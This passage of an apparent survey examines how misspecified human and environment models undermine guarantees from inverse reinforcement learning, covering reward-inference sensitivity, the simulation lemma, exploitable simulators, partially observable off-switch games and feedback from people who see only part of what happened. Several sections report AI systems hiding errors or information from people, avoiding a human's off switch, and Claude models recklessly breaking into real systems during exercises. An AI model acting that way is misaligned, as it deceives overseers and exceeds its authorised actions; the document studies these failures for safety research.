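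Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable explanation is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the absurd ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and account for differences such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Cultures and individuals disagree about what counts as rational, and nobody has found a simple procedure that extracts preferences from behaviour. But the shortest description of a person's behaviour may well include her goals and habits of thought, since these produce it. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones, which would refute the conjecture, but observing her behaviour still couldn't show which explanation is right.

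Evidence about how people reason might reveal what they want when their choices do not. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. An observer who could see the steps of her reasoning and knew what each one meant could tell which explanation was right.

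People infer each other's goals every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, which they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine needs such normative assumptions too. If its model class includes every possible planner, the class contains the one that describes the person, but behaviour cannot identify which one that is. A designer can narrow the class enough for behaviour to be informative, but the narrower class may exclude the real person.

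### Learning the biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested a middle course, in which a neural network learns from behaviour how a person plans. They had to assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This is not enough, because someone who consistently chose the worst actions for the opposite goals would behave just like an optimal person. They therefore also assumed either that the machine knows what the person wants in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal. In the second case, they trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to fit the data.

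They simulated twelve kinds of people in random 14 × 14 grid worlds. Six chose without noise: one was optimal, one was short-sighted, two were hyperbolic discounters, and two over- or underestimated how reliably their moves would work. The other six were noisy versions of these. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations, and its score was the reward earned by planning optimally for the reward function it inferred, as a percentage of the maximum.

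| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner, with known rewards in 7,000 tasks | 89.5% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Network that learns the planner, with neither aid | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes optimal choice | 71.9% |

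Learning people's biases worked better on average than assuming the wrong ones. But without an extra assumption, learning them was almost useless, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. With an optimal person, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, while the networks that learned the planner scored about 87%. Their conclusion holds for all six people who chose without noise, five of whom were biased. But the exact algorithm scored only 8.7% with a person whose only departure from optimal choice was Boltzmann noise, and over all twelve people it did worse than the networks that learned. The exact algorithm is therefore a better choice than learning only if the designer is confident that people make few random errors.

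The extra assumptions are also hard to meet outside a simulation. To supply the known rewards, somebody has to know what people really want in thousands of tasks, and behaviour alone cannot reveal that. Starting from an optimal planner makes sense only if people are nearly optimal. The simulated people also planned in the same way in every grid, whereas Shah and colleagues expect real people to have different biases in different tasks. A planner learned from tasks in which people's wishes are obvious could therefore be wrong in the tasks where people need the machine to work out what they want.

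## How far a small error in the human model can mislead

Nobody will have a perfect model of how people choose. A benefit theorem could still be useful if a nearly correct model always led to nearly correct preferences, but researchers disagree about whether it does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the model can make the inferred preferences badly wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that under certain conditions the error in the inferred preferences is limited by the size of the error in the model.

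### What it means for a model to be robust

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The person has a true reward function R* and actually follows rule g, so the machine observes the policy g(R*). The machine assumes a different rule, f, and infers a reward function R_h that would explain that policy, so f(R_h) = g(R*). It has unlimited data, so its mistakes don't come from a small sample.

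They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. Whatever the machine infers is therefore close to the truth.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart. The machine would therefore also have come close if its model had been right.
- f can produce every policy that g produces, so the machine never sees behaviour that its model considers impossible.
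- f and g are not the same function.

The first condition matters most. The second excludes flukes in which g happens to avoid the blind spots of f.

The definition needs a distance between reward functions. An earlier paper, Skalse and Abate (2023), *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did without one and asked only whether two reward functions have the same best policies or rank all policies alike. That approach cannot tell a slight error from a disaster. But the paper also proved that two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when they differ by a combination of three changes:

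- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping moves reward between moments, like a loan. For example, it can add γx to the reward for entering a situation and subtract x from the reward for leaving it one step later. After discounting, the two changes cancel.
- Redistribution changes the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same.

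The STARC distance, which Skalse and Abate use in the 2024 paper, ignores all three. It takes each of the two reward functions, removes whatever shaping and redistribution can change, and rescales the rest to length 1. The STARC distance is half the straight-line distance between the two results. A distance of 0 means the reward functions rank all policies alike, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Worst-case regret, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is low if and only if the distance is small.

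### Which errors are harmless

Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper describes every error that a model such as Boltzmann rationality tolerates. The model f is ε-robust to a person's real behaviour g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)), where t is a transformation that moves no reward function by more than ε. So the machine can tolerate a person who behaves exactly as its model would predict for someone with slightly different preferences. The extended version, Skalse and Abate (2024), *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corrects a constant in the formula for how different those preferences may be. For ε = 0.1, t can change the part of the reward function that affects rankings by up to about 20% of its length.

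An error of any size in the Boltzmann noise parameter β is harmless by this measure. If the machine assumes that β is 1 when it is really 2, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, but doubling every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. The size of the rewards can still matter for other purposes. For example, a machine that weighs the benefit of asking a person a question against the disruption to her could make the wrong choice if it doubles the benefit.

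If the machine only has to find the best policy in the same environment, the Boltzmann model can be much less accurate and still work. The 2023 paper shows that the model works for anyone who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. This includes a person who is careful in some situations and careless in others, but not one whose most frequent choice is a mistake.

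A model that assumes people choose optimally fares worst. Two reward functions can have the same best policies but rank the other policies differently, and optimal behaviour doesn't show which one the person has. Except in trivial environments, the model therefore fails the second condition for any sufficiently small ε, whatever g is.

### Small changes in behaviour

A designer may know that a model predicts people's choices to within a percentage point without knowing what is wrong with the model. Theorem 2 shows that this accuracy is enough exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. A behavioural model is continuous if a small enough change in rewards causes only a small change in behaviour, as in the Boltzmann model. Theorem 3 shows that no continuous model meets the condition in Theorem 2 if the distance between rewards is the STARC distance.

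Suppose a person chooses between A and B with β = 1. She chooses A 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to confuse the two cases. The STARC distance between the two reward functions is 1 because they rank the options in opposite orders.

This is less alarming than it sounds, since the wrong choice leaves her only 0.01 worse off. The extended paper acknowledges that the proof relies on reward functions very close to zero. But excluding small reward functions does not solve the problem, because two rewards can be large and still differ by only 0.01, as when A is worth 10.005 and B is worth 9.995.

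The designer would have to set a minimum for the difference itself, which requires knowing how strongly people care. If one option were always better by at least 1, the person would choose it at least 73% of the time, and an error of less than 23 percentage points could not make the worse option look better. Similarly, if the part of the reward function that affects behaviour has a known size, a small enough change in Boltzmann behaviour causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

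### Small errors in the discount rate or the environment

Researchers' estimates of how people discount future rewards vary considerably, so a machine is likely to get the discount factor γ slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove in Theorem 4 that if it does, the inference is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, however small the error. The theorem covers every model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including the optimal and Boltzmann models.

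Their explanation uses an environment with three states, in which a person can go directly from the first to the last or stop at the middle one on the way. Suppose the direct route is worth nothing, and the detour is a training course with a cost now and a payoff one step later. The person discounts at 0.90, but the machine assumes 0.91. With β = 1, she takes the course 73% of the time, from which the machine infers that the course is worth 1 more to her than the direct route. If the machine is given the payoff, which is 200, it solves 0.91 × 200 − cost = 1 and infers a cost of 181, when the real cost is 179.

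| | Cost now | Payoff next step | Value at 0.90 | Value at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | 179 | 200 | +1 | +3 |
| Inferred reward function | 181 | 200 | −1 | +1 |

Under the inferred reward function and the person's discount factor, the course is not worth taking, so the inferred function's STARC distance from the true reward function is 1. The error in the value of the course is the error in the discount factor times the payoff, here 0.01 × 200 = 2. If the payoff were 10 and the real cost 8, the machine would infer a cost of 8.1, and the course would still have a value of 0.9. With a discount error of 0.001, the payoff would have to exceed 1,000 for the course to wrongly appear not worth taking. The theorem holds for arbitrarily small errors because it allows large rewards that nearly cancel.

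The general proof works in a similar way. Whichever discount factor we use to compare reward functions, it differs from the person's or from the machine's. The extended paper shows that behaviour under one discount factor is compatible with reward functions that are almost opposites under another. These are sometimes two possible truths and sometimes two answers the machine could give, but in both cases the machine can end up with a reward function far from the truth. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, meaning nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart, and 0.5 is the distance from any reward function to complete indifference. Their description of the result is still fair, because if two reward functions are opposites, any answer except complete indifference is at least 0.71 from one of them.

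Sometimes the machine's errors cancel. A machine that also plans with a discount factor of 0.91 would value the course at +1 and choose it, as the person usually does. A Boltzmann learner that plans with the model it used for inference always selects the person's most frequent choices in the same environment. But then it could have just copied her. Hong and colleagues point out that the reason to infer a reward function is to use it in environments where there is nobody to copy. For example, if the payoff came immediately, the course would be worth 21 to the person but only 19 by the inferred reward function, so the machine would wrongly prefer an alternative worth 20.

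Theorem 5 makes the same claim about the transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. In Skalse and Abate's example, a person moves around a grid that may be slippery. On the slippery grid, an attempt to move right takes the person straight right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these movements, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. If both reverse the signs for movements to the left and give 0 for straight up and down, every attempted move has the same average reward under both.

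An observer therefore cannot tell from the person's behaviour on the slippery grid which reward function she has. On an ordinary grid, where moves always succeed, the first reward function rewards going right and the second rewards going left. Skalse and Abate prove that a discrepancy in the transition probabilities of a single action can cause this problem.

### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues represent the person's preferences as a list of numbers, θ. The machine picks the value of θ that makes the person's observed choices most probable under its model. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model by the KL divergence between the person's real policy and the assumed one, and the error in the inferred θ by its squared distance from the true θ.

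The first result is negative and applies to people who choose from a continuous range of actions. Suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and prefers low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if θ is near 1. The machine sees her pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. But suppose that people with θ near 0 also enormously overvalue a tiny interval around exactly 1. The observed choice is then the most likely one for someone with θ near 0, and the inference is as wrong as it could be. Because the interval is so narrow, this quirk barely changes the person's policy, and the KL divergence between that policy and the machine's model of it is tiny.

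Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice. The quirk has to affect exactly the actions the machine happened to observe, while almost identical actions remain improbable. The person would also have to take those actions very rarely, because if she took them often, the divergence would be large.

Their positive result excludes such quirks with an assumption called strong log-concavity. For every action, the log of its probability has to curve downwards as θ changes, by at least some amount c everywhere. Then

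expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

With unlimited data, the inferred θ is the one that gives the machine's model its lowest average log loss. That loss can't be lower than the loss of the person's real policy, and the model's loss at the true θ exceeds the real policy's by exactly the average KL divergence. The model's loss at the true θ is therefore higher than at the inferred θ by at most the KL divergence. By strong log-concavity, it is higher by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two, so the squared distance is at most 2/c times the divergence. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01 nats, the squared error is at most 0.04 and the error is at most 0.2.

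The assumption roughly means that an action which becomes less attractive as θ rises can't become attractive again as θ rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple exception in a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6, because it can lead towards either of two goals. The bound does not cover this case, even though the person acts sensibly.

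They also bound the KL divergence that results from a wrong discount factor. If γ₁ is the person's discount factor and γ₂ the machine's, the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / [(1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)]

The bound on how far the person's behavior diverges from the model shrinks in proportion to the error in the discount factor, but the constant is very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the bound is 500 nats. For comparison, if a person always takes the same action and the model picks among the five at random, the person diverges from the model by only 1.6 nats. The bound falls below 0.01 nats only if the two discount factors agree to about seven decimal places. A similar formula covers a wrong transition function. When discount factors are close to 1, these formulas therefore offer little practical reassurance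 without experiments.

Hong and colleagues' first experiments used three 8 × 4 grids, each with lava, a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The machine had to infer the goal's value, between 1 and 4, from a simulated person who either underestimated the chance of going astray or discounted the future too much. The next experiments used versions of the computer game Lunar Lander. There the machine had to infer the landing pad's position from a simulated player who misjudged the engines or was still learning. In all these cases, a smaller KL divergence came with a smaller error in the inferred reward.

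They then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The machine modeled them as a mixture of the imitation policy and a near-optimal player. As the share of the imitation policy increased, the machine inferred the position of the landing pad more accurately.

These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The machine had to infer only one number, from a known range, and the experiments measured the error in that number rather than the harm from acting on it. In the experiment with human data, each improvement moved the model directly towards the policy that generated the test data. Improvements made in practice may correct one mistake while leaving or adding another. In Milli and Dragan's example, a more accurate model led to worse inferences because the prior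 was also wrong.

### Why the two sides disagree

The theorems are compatible because they measure error differently. In the choice between A and B, mistaking a difference of 0.01 for −0.01 is a squared error of 0.0004 by Hong and colleagues' measure, but the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's. In the training example, the machine overestimates the cost by only about 1%, but this reverses the ranking.

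Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' distance is a poor guide to what happens when a machine acts on the inferred reward. Two reward functions can be very close by this measure and rank all policies in opposite orders, or far apart and rank them identically. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist and leave them to future work. The STARC distance has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't reflect how much is at stake. A reversed preference between two nearly equal options counts as much as one between life and death. Benefit theorems are stated in terms of reward gained or lost, so a bound in units of reward is also useful.

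The assumptions also differ. Hong and colleagues assume that only one value of θ fits the data best. They call this "rather strong" but consider the problem separate from misspecification. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption is false in most real cases. They also call strong log-concavity an opaque condition and say that Hong and colleagues mostly don't examine whether it is plausible. In the training example, the person's choices reveal only a combination of the cost and the payoff, so several values of θ fit equally well unless the machine already knows one of the two.

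Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case, and they acknowledge that a single pair of contrived reward functions is enough to violate it. A smaller set of candidate reward functions might avoid this problem. If payoffs in the training example couldn't exceed 50, a discount error of 0.01 would change the value of the course by at most 0.5, too little to reverse a preference worth 1. The guarantee can also be probabilistic. If a set contains the true reward function with probability 95%, the machine infers only members of that set, and the model is robust within it, then the inferred reward function is close to the true one with probability at least 95%.

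But Skalse and Abate note that the true reward function has to be in the smaller set, so the designer has to know in advance which large rewards people might trade off against each other.

For a proof of benefit, Skalse and Abate's results matter more. They show that no theorem can guarantee an inferred reward within a small STARC distance of the true one if it allows every reward function and assumes only that the discount factor or transition function is approximately right. For ordinary engineering, Hong and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect that better models of people will help, but they warn that someone who relies on their bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

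### Learning from slightly mistaken experts

Even a correct behavioural model may not be enough when the environment changes. Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one environment can lead to opposite behaviour in another, as on the slippery grid. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) address this by letting the machine choose the environments in which it watches an expert. The machine could, for instance, vary the road conditions in a driving simulator.

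If the expert fits the machine's model, the machine's largest loss in any of the available environments provably shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. Outside those environments, there may be a further loss that more demonstrations cannot remove, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward function.

An appendix extends the result to experts who are slightly mistaken about the objective or more or less random than the machine assumes. Up to a constant factor,

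machine's loss ≤ usual error from limited data + expert's own loss

The second term is the most reward that the expert loses in any available environment by acting as she does. No number of demonstrations can remove it. With unlimited data, the machine would act exactly as the expert does in those environments, so it would do only as well as she does.

If the expert's noise level differs from the assumed one, the second term grows with the square of the relative error, so a 20% error can cause up to four times as much loss as a 10% error. Skalse and Abate found the same kind of error harmless, but they considered only how the inferred reward ranks policies. Villin and colleagues' measure of value includes a bonus for random behaviour, so the best policy also depends on how large the rewards are relative to this bonus.

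The bound assumes that a single alternative reward function explains the expert's behaviour perfectly in every available environment. Theorem 1 allows a similar kind of error, but the bound also requires the error to look the same everywhere. A person with false beliefs about how the world works would often violate this requirement, because she might seem to want one thing in one environment and something else in another. The bound also assumes that the reward function is a weighted sum of known features and that the environments have finitely many states and actions.

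The alternative reward function must also be close to the true one. In directions that the demonstrations can reveal, the distance between their weights may be at most 1/[ηB·H(H + 1)], where η is the assumed noise parameter (higher means less random), B is the maximum size of the features and H is the number of steps in a demonstration. Villin and colleagues' experiments used η = 20, B = 1 and H = 100, which would allow a distance of about 0.000005, although the full list of weights could have a length of up to 1. The condition is much less strict for short tasks and noisier experts. The experts in these experiments fitted the machine's model exactly, so the results don't test how well the method works when the model has larger errors.

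### From reward error to lost benefit

Suppose the inferred reward differs from the true one by at most d at every step, whatever happens. A machine that finds the best policy for the inferred reward then loses at most

2d/(1 − γ)

compared with the best policy for the true reward, provided that it plans with the right transition function. The total discounted error over an endless series of steps is at most d + γd + γ²d + …, which equals d/(1 − γ). The machine may therefore overrate its chosen policy by up to d/(1 − γ) and underrate the truly best one by the same amount. It will not choose a policy whose true value falls short by more than the sum of the two.

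The bound is tight. If one action has a true reward of d at every step and another has −d, the machine may estimate both rewards as 0 and pick the second action every time, which loses exactly 2d/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.99, a machine that would provide a benefit of 5 using the true reward is guaranteed to leave the person no worse off only if d is at most 0.025.

Shaping and positive scaling do not affect which policy is best, so it is enough for some shaped and rescaled version of the inferred reward to be within d of the true reward. But this bound has to hold for every step the machine could take, including steps the person never took, about which her behaviour may have revealed very little.

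Combined with Hong and colleagues' bound, this shows how accurate a behavioural model has to be. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the feature vector has length at most 1, so that d is no larger than the error in θ. With unlimited data, the loss is then at most [2/(1 − γ)] · √(2 · KL/c). If γ is 0.99 and c is 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats allows a loss of up to 40, where rewards between 0 and 1 could total at most 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the divergence would have to be no more than about 0.000006 nats. If a person chooses each of two options about equally often, the model would have to predict the probabilities to within about 0.2 percentage points.

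## When the environment is not the one assumed

A machine that has a person's preferences exactly right can still harm her if its plans work in its model of the world but not in the world itself. The last section's bound on lost benefit, 2d/(1 − γ), does not cover this case because it assumes that the machine plans with the right transition function. A wrong transition function can also distort the preferences that a machine infers, as on the slippery grid, but this section first assumes that the machine has the right preferences and only its model of the environment is wrong.

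### The simulation lemma

The standard result is the simulation lemma, which limits how far a machine can misjudge the value of a policy, given the error in its model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy is worth more than 1/(1 − γ). For each state and action, the model's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and assumed probabilities of every possible next state. The largest such sum is the L1 error, e. Half of e is the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If the model's only error is to assume that an action always works when it works 99% of the time, e is 0.02.

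Let V be a policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, and let D be the largest gap between them in any state. The immediate reward is the same in both, so the gap comes from what happens next:

V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V + γP̂(V − V̂)

Here P and P̂ average over next states with the true and the assumed probabilities. In the first term, misplacing e/2 of the probability can change the average of V by at most e/2 times the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The second term averages a gap that is never larger than D. Therefore

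D ≤ γe/[2(1 − γ)] + γD, and so D ≤ γe/[2(1 − γ)²]

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much loss a single wrong step can cause, and the other reflects how many steps there are. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 4,950 times e.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the lemma overstates the damage, because it lets the model misplace another e/2 of the probability at every step, including probability that was already in the wrong place. In fact, at least (1 − e/2)^t of it is still in the right place after t steps. Using this, they proved a bound that no one can improve:

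D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/[1 − γ(1 − e/2)]

| γ | Largest possible value | e | Simulation lemma | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.72 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.02 | 99 | 49.7 |

The last row shows how a small error builds up. In this example, a device earns 1 at every step but has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. A model that omits breakdowns values the device at 100, when it is worth about 50.3. The lemma's bound of 99 rules out almost no errors, and even the tight bound allows an error of half the scale.

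Lobel and Parr also show that a machine that finds the best policy for its model loses at most twice this gap compared with the best policy for the real world. Suppose the best policy is worth 90 and the person would earn 80 without the machine. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees no harm to her only if the model misplaces at most about one part in 1,900 of the probability for every state and every action. That includes states nobody has visited, where the designer has no data to check the model against.

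### Learning from nearly correct features

Real environments have too many states to list, so a learner usually describes each option by a limited number of features and estimates its value as a weighted sum of them. The learner is misspecified if no weights give exactly the right values. If some weights give nearly the right values everywhere, one might still expect the learner to find a nearly optimal policy quickly.

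Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a machine may need an exponential number of attempts. In their example, the machine repeatedly goes left or right down a tree. With 30 levels, the tree has about 537 million leaves, and only one gives a reward, which is 1. Each leaf's features are a random direction in a space of about 16,000 dimensions, where almost all such directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the machine uses the rewarded leaf's features as weights, its estimate is 1 for that leaf and within 0.1 of zero for every other leaf.

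The features therefore fit the true values to within 0.1, yet they don't help the machine find the winning leaf. Each losing leaf gives a reward of zero, whichever of the remaining leaves is the winner, so the machine has to try about half the leaves on average, even though it knows the layout of the tree perfectly. If the features fitted the values exactly, a manageable number of attempts would be enough in an environment like this one, where nothing is random.

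Du and colleagues prove a similar result for features that nearly fit the transition probabilities, but it depends heavily on how error is measured. They allow a small error in the probability of each next state separately. With 10,000 possible next states, errors of 0.0001 in each can add up to an L1 error of 1, which puts half of the probability on the wrong states. If the L1 error itself is small, as in the simulation lemma, known methods work without an exponential number of attempts.

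Within weeks, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) showed in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* that the exponential number of trials comes from demanding too much accuracy. If d features fit the values to within ε, a learner can find an option within about 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best by trying at most about 4d · ln(ln d) + 16 well-chosen options, which grows only slightly faster than d. With 1,000 features and an ε of 0.001, about 7,700 trials are enough to get within 0.09, however many options there are, but for some sets of features, getting within 0.002 takes more than 10 trillion trials.

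Van Roy and Dong (2019) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds*, and Du and colleagues accept that the follow-up work shows their bound to be about as strong as it can be. The milder result also applies to the tree. However, with 16,000 features and an ε of 0.1, it guarantees only a value within 36 of the best, which is meaningless when the best value is 1.

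The error bound is larger for decisions that unfold over time. Lattimore and colleagues guarantee an error of at most a constant times ε√d/(1 − γ)², and they believe the factor of 1/(1 − γ)² cannot be removed. With d = 100 features and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the bound is about 100,000 times the original error ε, multiplied by the constant. The guarantee also requires that the learner can test any situation it chooses, which is possible in a simulator but rarely with a person.

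In ordinary prediction, the learner only has to be right on average over the kind of cases it trained on, so its error stays close to ε, without the factor √d. The factor appears when the learner has to choose, because the option with the highest estimate may well be one whose value it overestimates.

### Simulators that a planner can exploit

Suppose a simulator estimates the value of 1,000 delivery routes. Its estimates are correct for 999 of them, the best of which is worth 50, but it estimates the last at 60 when that route is worth nothing. The average error is only 0.06, but a machine that plans with the simulator will pick the last route every time and get nothing instead of 50.

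In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) propose training simulators through a game between two players. One looks for the policy whose value in the simulator differs most from its value in the real world. The other adjusts the simulator to make this largest difference as small as possible. A simulator can be perfect by this standard even if it predicts badly. For example, if a television in the background shows random static, a simulator that leaves out the static has a huge L1 error but gives every policy the right value.

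Dann and colleagues prove that finding the policy that best exploits the simulator is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which an agent earns reward for reaching situations where the simulator's next prediction is wrong. The designers can then collect real data in those situations and retrain the simulator. In experiments on control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that matter by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator did almost as well in the real environment as the best policies.

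Their guarantee shows what happens if no available simulator is right. Over many rounds of the game, with rewards between 0 and 1,

average gap in value ≤ γ/(1 − γ)^(3/2) · √[½ · (K + regret per round)]

K is the KL divergence between the real transitions and those of the best available simulator, summed with discounting over the steps of the policies tried. K is zero if one of the simulators is correct. Otherwise it stays positive however long the game lasts, even though regret per round shrinks as the simulator learns. With γ = 0.99, an average divergence of 0.0002 nats per step raises the bound to 99, and no policy is worth more than 100.

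The method also needs data from the parts of the real environment where the simulator is most misleading. Collecting these data is reasonable for a robot arm in a laboratory, but not if the policy that exploits the simulator's errors would injure someone. Planning for the worst environment in a set avoids such trials, but only if the designer can specify a set that contains the real environment.

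AI systems not covered by any benefit theorem can also start from a false premise about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic at first attributed the break-ins to this false premise, but later concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly.

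### Asking a human who sees only part of the situation

An environment model also includes assumptions about who can see what. In the original off-switch game, the human's decision depends on U, the true value of the proposed action. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) studied what happens if the human and the machine each see only part of what determines U.

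In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, which she knows and the machine doesn't. The machine writes code that works on only one of the versions, and it knows which one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
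| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, the human can base her decision only on her version number. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The pair earns 1 on average. They would earn 1.75, the most any pair of policies can earn, if the machine ran code for version 1.0 without asking and asked only about code for version 2.0.

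Once the machine has written code for version 1.0, running it immediately is worth 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Asking the human first is worth −0.5, because the human refuses on the version where the code would have worked and approves on the one where it fails. Deferring to a perfectly rational human is therefore worse than both alternatives, unlike in the original game.

A designer who relied on the original theorem and built a machine that always asks would earn 0.75 less in this game than with the better policy, but still more than with a machine that always acts, which earns 0.5. The better policy depends on the machine correctly identifying the version its code was for. If it were wrong more than 37.5% of the time, always asking would be better.

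Garber and colleagues also show that the original result, that always asking is optimal, holds if the machine's observations add nothing to what the human already knows, even if she doesn't know everything. It also holds if the machine can tell her everything it has seen. But partial improvements in her information can make the machine ask less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the best pair of policies earns 1 and the machine always asks. When she sees the whole number, the best pair earns 1.33, but the machine runs one type of code without asking.

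This is an improvement by the standard of a benefit theorem, because the human is better off on average. Garber and colleagues argue that deference still matters because the payoff function may not capture everything she wants. If it doesn't, a machine that avoids her off switch to increase that payoff could harm her in ways that neither she nor the machine has modelled.

### When a helpful machine hides information

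A machine can also influence what the human sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether a machine that fully shares the human's goals would ever choose to show her less. They define an action as interfering with observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same reward but give her more information.

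In one example, a human asks for a list of available versions of CUDA, a software package for graphics processors. Some of them are incompatible with her other software. The machine can see which ones, but it can't tell her and can only remove versions from the list. The best policy is to remove the incompatible ones, so that she can pick any version that is left. A human who knew this policy would learn more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that the machine never needs to interfere in this way if it has no private information, or if it can send the human messages freely.

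A machine may also hide or change information in order to learn. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers, and the machine wants to know whether she prefers those with fast graphics processors, because it will have to choose for her later. If neither computer has one, the machine can't learn this from her choice. It can find out by making one of them appear to have a fast graphics processor. She could reveal this preference through an agreed code, such as picking the first computer if she likes graphics processors, but few people would do that. If she can tell the machine directly, the incentive disappears.

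Human error can also give the machine an incentive to withhold information. In a third example, a command has two settings, and one is better than the other by either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual tells the human which setting is better and by how much. A short summary tells her only which is better, so she expects a difference of 4. If she follows the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks the better setting 98% of the time after reading the summary and gains 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she picks it 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, and gains 3.86 on average. The machine therefore gives her the summary.

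All of these policies are optimal only if the machine's model is right. If the model wrongly marks a CUDA version as incompatible, the machine removes that version from the list, and the human can't correct the mistake because she never sees the option. The summary does no harm in a game where the size of the difference has no other use, but the human may need that number for a decision that the machine's model leaves out. Emmons and colleagues prove that a human who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world, however much the machine interferes, but few users of a real assistant would know its policy that well.

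### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

The usual way of training language models on people's comparisons assumes that people see everything relevant. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a machine learns when people don't see everything. In their model, a person forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, and compares options by their expected value under that belief. The machine treats her judgments as if they were about what really happened, so it learns to make things look good to her.

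Suppose an assistant can try to install a program, and the attempt succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure is worth −5, and a failure with hidden error messages is worth −6 because it is harder to repair. Skipping the installation is worth 0. When the log is empty, the person thinks the assistant is equally likely to have skipped the installation or hidden a failure, so she values the empty log at −3.

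| What the assistant does | True average value | Value to the person who sees the log |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides any errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −3 |

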